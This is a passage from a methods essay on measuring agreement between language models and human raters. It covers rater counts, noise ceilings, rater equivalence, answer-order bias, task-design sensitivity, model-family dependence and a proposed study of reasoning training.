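With one rater per item, the correct model scores worse than a model that always gives the majority answer. One rater's answer is always a 100/0 or 0/100 split, so TVD measures only how often the model matches a randomly chosen person, which favors the majority answer. Even with a million items, the correct model would still score worse, at 0.48, if each item had one rater. With ten raters per item, it easily beats the majority-answer model, but its measured lead over the uniform guess is only 0.03, when the true difference is 0.10.

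Pandita and colleagues' simulation can't show this reversal because its model B is too noisy. Post-trained models often have the opposite fault, giving answers that vary too little, so such a model could appear to agree with people best in a study with very few raters.

Some metrics fall between these two. One compares the models item by item and counts how often each is closer to the human ratings. Homan and colleagues point out that a small change in an item's scores often doesn't change which model wins. Model A, with an error of 0.10, would still beat model B, with an error of 0.12, if A's error rose to 0.11. In their simulations of numerical ratings, this metric benefited more from additional items, while the average error benefited more from additional raters.

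### How high could any model score?

When the target is people's average rating, the number of raters also limits how high a model can score. Each person's rating consists of the item's true average plus some individual deviation. *Single-rater reliability*, written ρ, is the share of the variation in individual ratings that comes from real differences between items. Averaging k raters leaves those differences intact and divides the variance of the deviations by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

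ρₖ = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula that Wu and colleagues applied to two halves of a sample. A model that knew the true averages exactly would have a correlation of √ρₖ with the measured ones, so this is the noise ceiling. With a single-rater reliability of 0.2, which is low but realistic for subjective ratings, the results are:

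| Raters | Reliability of the average | Highest attainable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 2.0 / 2.8 = 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 6.0 / 6.8 = 0.88 | 0.94 |

Suppose two studies both report a correlation of 0.60 between a model and people, but the first used three raters per item and the second used ten. The model would then have reached 92% of the ceiling in the first study and 71% in the second. A reader who didn't know the ceilings would think the model had done equally well in both.

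Dividing by the ceiling matters when comparing different kinds of item. People's ratings are often least reliable on the most subjective questions, so a model can appear to fail there when much of its low score comes from the unreliable ratings. The division doesn't change the order of models on a single set of items, because every model's score is divided by the same number.

### How many people is a model worth?

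A share of the ceiling is hard to relate to a practical decision, such as whether to replace some of the raters with a model. *Rater equivalence* gives the model's worth as a number of people. It is the size of the panel whose average rating would be as close to the true average as the model's rating is. If R is the model's correlation with the true average, estimated by dividing its measured correlation by the ceiling, the panel size is the k for which ρₖ = R²:

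k = R²(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R²))

In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) published figures that allow this calculation. They asked 921 people how strongly properties such as pleasantness apply to a word, either alone or in a sentence written to strengthen or weaken the association. They compared averages of eight people's ratings with the average ratings of four language models. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

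| | Single-rater reliability | Ceiling, eight raters | Models' correlation with people | Share of ceiling | Worth in raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 2.7 |
| Weakening sentence | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 5.2 |
| Strengthening sentence | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 4.1 |

The models correlate most strongly with people on words alone, but they are worth the fewest raters there because individual people are more reliable on that task. These rater counts are rough. Based on the published intervals, the models could be worth about 2 to 4 raters on words alone and 3 to 8 on weakening sentences.

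Li and colleagues applied the same idea to whole distributions and found that a panel of 32 LLM judges was worth between two and four people on language-inference questions. A simpler check is to compare the model with each rater in turn. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 36 people rate how well types of advertisement suited the text around them. They compared each rater with the average of the other 35, and in 29 of the 36 cases GPT-5's ratings correlated with that average better than the rater's own did. Each rater has to be left out of the average because including their ratings would inflate their correlation with it. The result suggests that GPT-5 was worth more than one typical rater on this task, but it doesn't show how many more.

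The formula treats each person's deviation from the average as noise. If half the raters find a joke hilarious and the other half find it offensive, a large panel will give a very reliable average that matches nobody's opinion. This form of rater equivalence is therefore appropriate only when the goal is to predict the average.

### Asking the same question in several ways

Even with excellent human data, the comparison can be misleading if the models are responding to the format of a question. For example, a model might pick option A 80% of the time, regardless of what the option is. It would then seem to strongly favour "yes" when "yes" is option A, and "no" when the order is reversed. Averaging the results from both orders gives 50/50, which correctly shows that the model has expressed no opinion.

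Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found something close to this in real models. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US government survey about people's lives, and read the token probabilities of the answer letters. All the models showed a substantial bias in how often they chose A, and most models with no more than a few billion parameters strongly favored it. The researchers had moved the answers around but kept the letters in alphabetical order, so A always came first. They then repeated the test with A in different positions, and the bias remained.

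The models' bias toward certain answer letters created an apparent trend with model size. In the original answer order, larger models gave more varied answers, as if they represented a wider range of people. This difference largely disappeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over different orders. Base models of every size then gave nearly uniform answers, which were on average no closer to the census results than to a uniform guess. A ranking based on the original order would therefore have reflected how strongly each model preferred certain letters.

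This also changes how to read scores for different social groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed closest to whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers, because the models' own answers were nearly uniform. This held on opinion surveys as well. It is a simpler explanation than the one earlier studies had suggested, which was that models represent some groups better because those groups wrote more of the training text.

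These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the divergence from the census started to fall after instruction tuning in models with more than 70 billion parameters, so current models may have much weaker letter biases. Any study that uses lettered options should still include the check, since it takes little effort.

Fixing the answer order doesn't remove every problem of this kind. In September 2026, Reiter, Kern and colleagues reported in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* how seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs. The designs used the same definitions but varied whether the model judged the two together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

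When Reiter and colleagues repeated the same design with the same model, the labels hardly changed, with a median chance-corrected agreement of 0.91. The median fell to 0.76 between different designs. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and design. Repeating one prompt several times, as many studies do, would therefore have made the labels look more stable than they were.

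Task design also affects human ratings, but less than it affects models' ratings. An earlier study collected 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets using five versions of the task, none of which asked about confidence. The fairest comparison is with the six versions given to models without a confidence question.

| Variation between task designs (standard deviation) | People | Models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
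| Share labelled offensive | 3.3 points | 4.6 points | 1.4 |
| Share labelled as hate speech | 2.7 points | 5.1 points | 1.9 |

The human and model versions were not identical, so these ratios are approximate. Judging both qualities together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points. A design tested only on people may still distort the models' answers.

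The most serious problem for comparing models is that the same change affects them differently. Showing six tweets at a time raised the share that three models labelled as hate speech and lowered it for four others. If agreement scores also vary this way, two research teams with equally sensible prompts could rank the same models differently and find different correlations with reasoning benchmarks. Reiter and colleagues recommend testing at least two designs, and more when the exact share matters. They did not test step-by-step reasoning, which could add more variation.

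### Fifty models are not fifty independent cases

Once each model has a trustworthy agreement score, the designer can compare these scores with the models' reasoning scores. The usual correlation treats every model as independent evidence, but models in the same family often share training data and methods, so a family that happens to do well on both tests will be counted several times.

The size of this problem depends on how much of the variation lies between families. Suppose a study covers n models, with m in each family. Write a for the share of the variation in benchmark scores that lies between families, and b for the same share of whatever variation in agreement the benchmark leaves unexplained. The study then contains about as much information as

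n / (1 + (m − 1)ab)

independent models. With 40 models in five families of eight, and both shares at 0.7, that is 40/4.43, or about nine.

A *mixed-effects model* handles this by giving each family its own offset. For model i in family f, it takes the form

agreementᵢ = α + β × benchmarkᵢ + γ × log(sizeᵢ) + δ × dateᵢ + u_f + errorᵢ

Here β is how much agreement changes with the benchmark score when size and release date stay the same. The offset u_f is how far the whole family lies above or below the others. The method assumes that the offsets come from one normal distribution and estimates its spread, rather than estimating each offset separately. This keeps a family with only two models from having an extreme offset by chance. Designers can add offsets for items, raters and task designs in the same way. Reiter and colleagues used this method to estimate how much variation came from the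 choice of model and how much from the task design. For offensive language, the design mattered more, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points compared with 3.3 for the model. These figures include the designs that asked for confidence.

The spread of the offsets is hard to estimate from only a few families. A mixed-effects model also can't separate the effects of size, date and training if they always change together.

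*Partial correlation* shows how serious this second problem is. It is the correlation that remains between two quantities, x and y, after removing what a third quantity, z, can predict about each:

r(x,y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose benchmark scores and agreement have a correlation of 0.80, benchmark scores and the logarithm of size 0.85, and agreement and the logarithm of size 0.80. These numbers are invented, but they are similar to some of the published ones. The partial correlation is then

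(0.80 − 0.68) / √(0.2775 × 0.36) ≈ 0.38

Controlling for model size reduces the strong correlation to a modest 0.38. With 15 independent models, the 95% interval for that partial correlation would run from −0.19 to 0.76, which is too wide to show whether reasoning scores add anything to what size already predicts. About 29 independent models would be needed to distinguish it from zero. Using estimated sizes for commercial models would also leave some of the influence of size in the result. Testing only the leading models wouldn't be enough, because there are few of them and their scores fall in a narrow range.

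Paired comparisons avoid much of this. They measure the difference in agreement scores between two versions of the same starting model, one with reasoning training and one without. Both versions have the same size, architecture and pretraining data, so these can't explain the difference. The closest pairs are checkpoints from immediately before and after RLVR, like those the Allen Institute for AI published for OLMo 2. An even better comparison would give the pre-RLVR checkpoint an equal amount of further training without verifiable rewards, since any further training might change how a model answers.

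The number of pairs matters more than the number of items. Testing one pair on 10,000 items measures the effect precisely for that pair but provides little evidence about other pairs. If the effect of reasoning training on TVD varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.03 (an assumption), the margin of error on the average effect is about 0.037 with five pairs and about 0.014 with 20.

### A design that could give a clear answer

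The following design would test the main hypotheses on adults living in the United States. Repeating it in a second country would show whether the results are specific to Americans.

Researchers write 900 new questions with two options each, so that no model can have seen the answers in training. A third ask whether an act is wrong, a third whether a comment is offensive, and a third which of two short stories is better. In a pilot, 20 people answer each question. The researchers then sort the questions into three groups by the normalised entropy of the answers, and keep 50 questions of each type from each group, or 450 in total.

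| Group | Normalised entropy | Split of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most people agree | below 0.5 | more lopsided than 89/11 |
| Some disagreement | 0.5 to 0.8 | between 89/11 and 76/24 |
| Contested | above 0.8 | more even than 76/24 |

Fifty new people answer each of the 450 questions. The pilot answers can't be reused for scoring because they were partly due to chance and also determined how the questions were grouped. If people really split 80/20 on a question but happened to split 60/40 in the pilot, the question would land in the contested group, and scoring against the pilot answers would penalize a model that correctly predicted 80/20. With 50 raters, a model that predicts the true split exactly has an average TVD of about 0.055 on a 60/40 question, compared with 0.12 with ten.

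The pilot takes 18,000 ratings and the main study 22,500, which together require 450 people if each answers 90 questions. This is far more than 1,000 ratings because the differences of interest are small and the design has to measure them separately in each group. The procedure could first be tested cheaply on DICES, in which the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations.

Each model gives its own verdict 20 times per question and separately states what percentage of US adults would choose each option. The verdicts are used to calculate majority accuracy, and the percentages are used to calculate TVD. The results include TVD for each group, alongside the scores of a uniform guess and of a sample of 50 people resampled from the raters. They also include how well the stated percentages predict which questions divide people, which a model cannot do just by hedging on every question. The main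 result is the average over four task designs, with the options in both orders.

**Models.** The study uses 20 pairs of models. The two models in each pair share a starting model, but only one has had reasoning training. The pairs should come from as many families as possible, and researchers may have to train some of the models themselves. Any model with a thinking mode answers with it on and with it off during the same week. To measure the correlation with reasoning scores, the study adds other models until it has four of known size from each of 18 families. By the formula above, with both shares at 0.7, those 72 models are equivalent to about 29 independent ones. Finding that many suitable families could be the hardest part. The researchers run the reasoning benchmarks themselves, under the same conditions for every model, and choose benchmarks on which scores still differ widely.

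They should also publish in advance which results would count against each hypothesis. The thresholds below are based on a smallest meaningful change of 0.02 in TVD, or about 6 points on SIMBENCH.

| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Reasoning scores predict agreement beyond what size and date predict | The 95% interval for the partial correlation lies entirely below 0.4 |
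| Smaller models match people better | Within families, TVD falls as size increases in all three groups |
| Reasoning training reduces agreement | The 95% interval for the average increase in TVD over the 20 pairs lies entirely below 0.02 |
| It does so by making answers too uniform | TVD rises just as much on questions where most people agree, or the increase remains after flattening the model's probabilities |
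| Thinking longer reduces agreement | With thinking on, the 95% interval for the average increase in TVD lies entirely below 0.02 |

If the interval for the third hypothesis ran from 0.01 to 0.04, reasoning training would have some effect, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it was large enough to matter. To find out, they would need more pairs rather than more questions.
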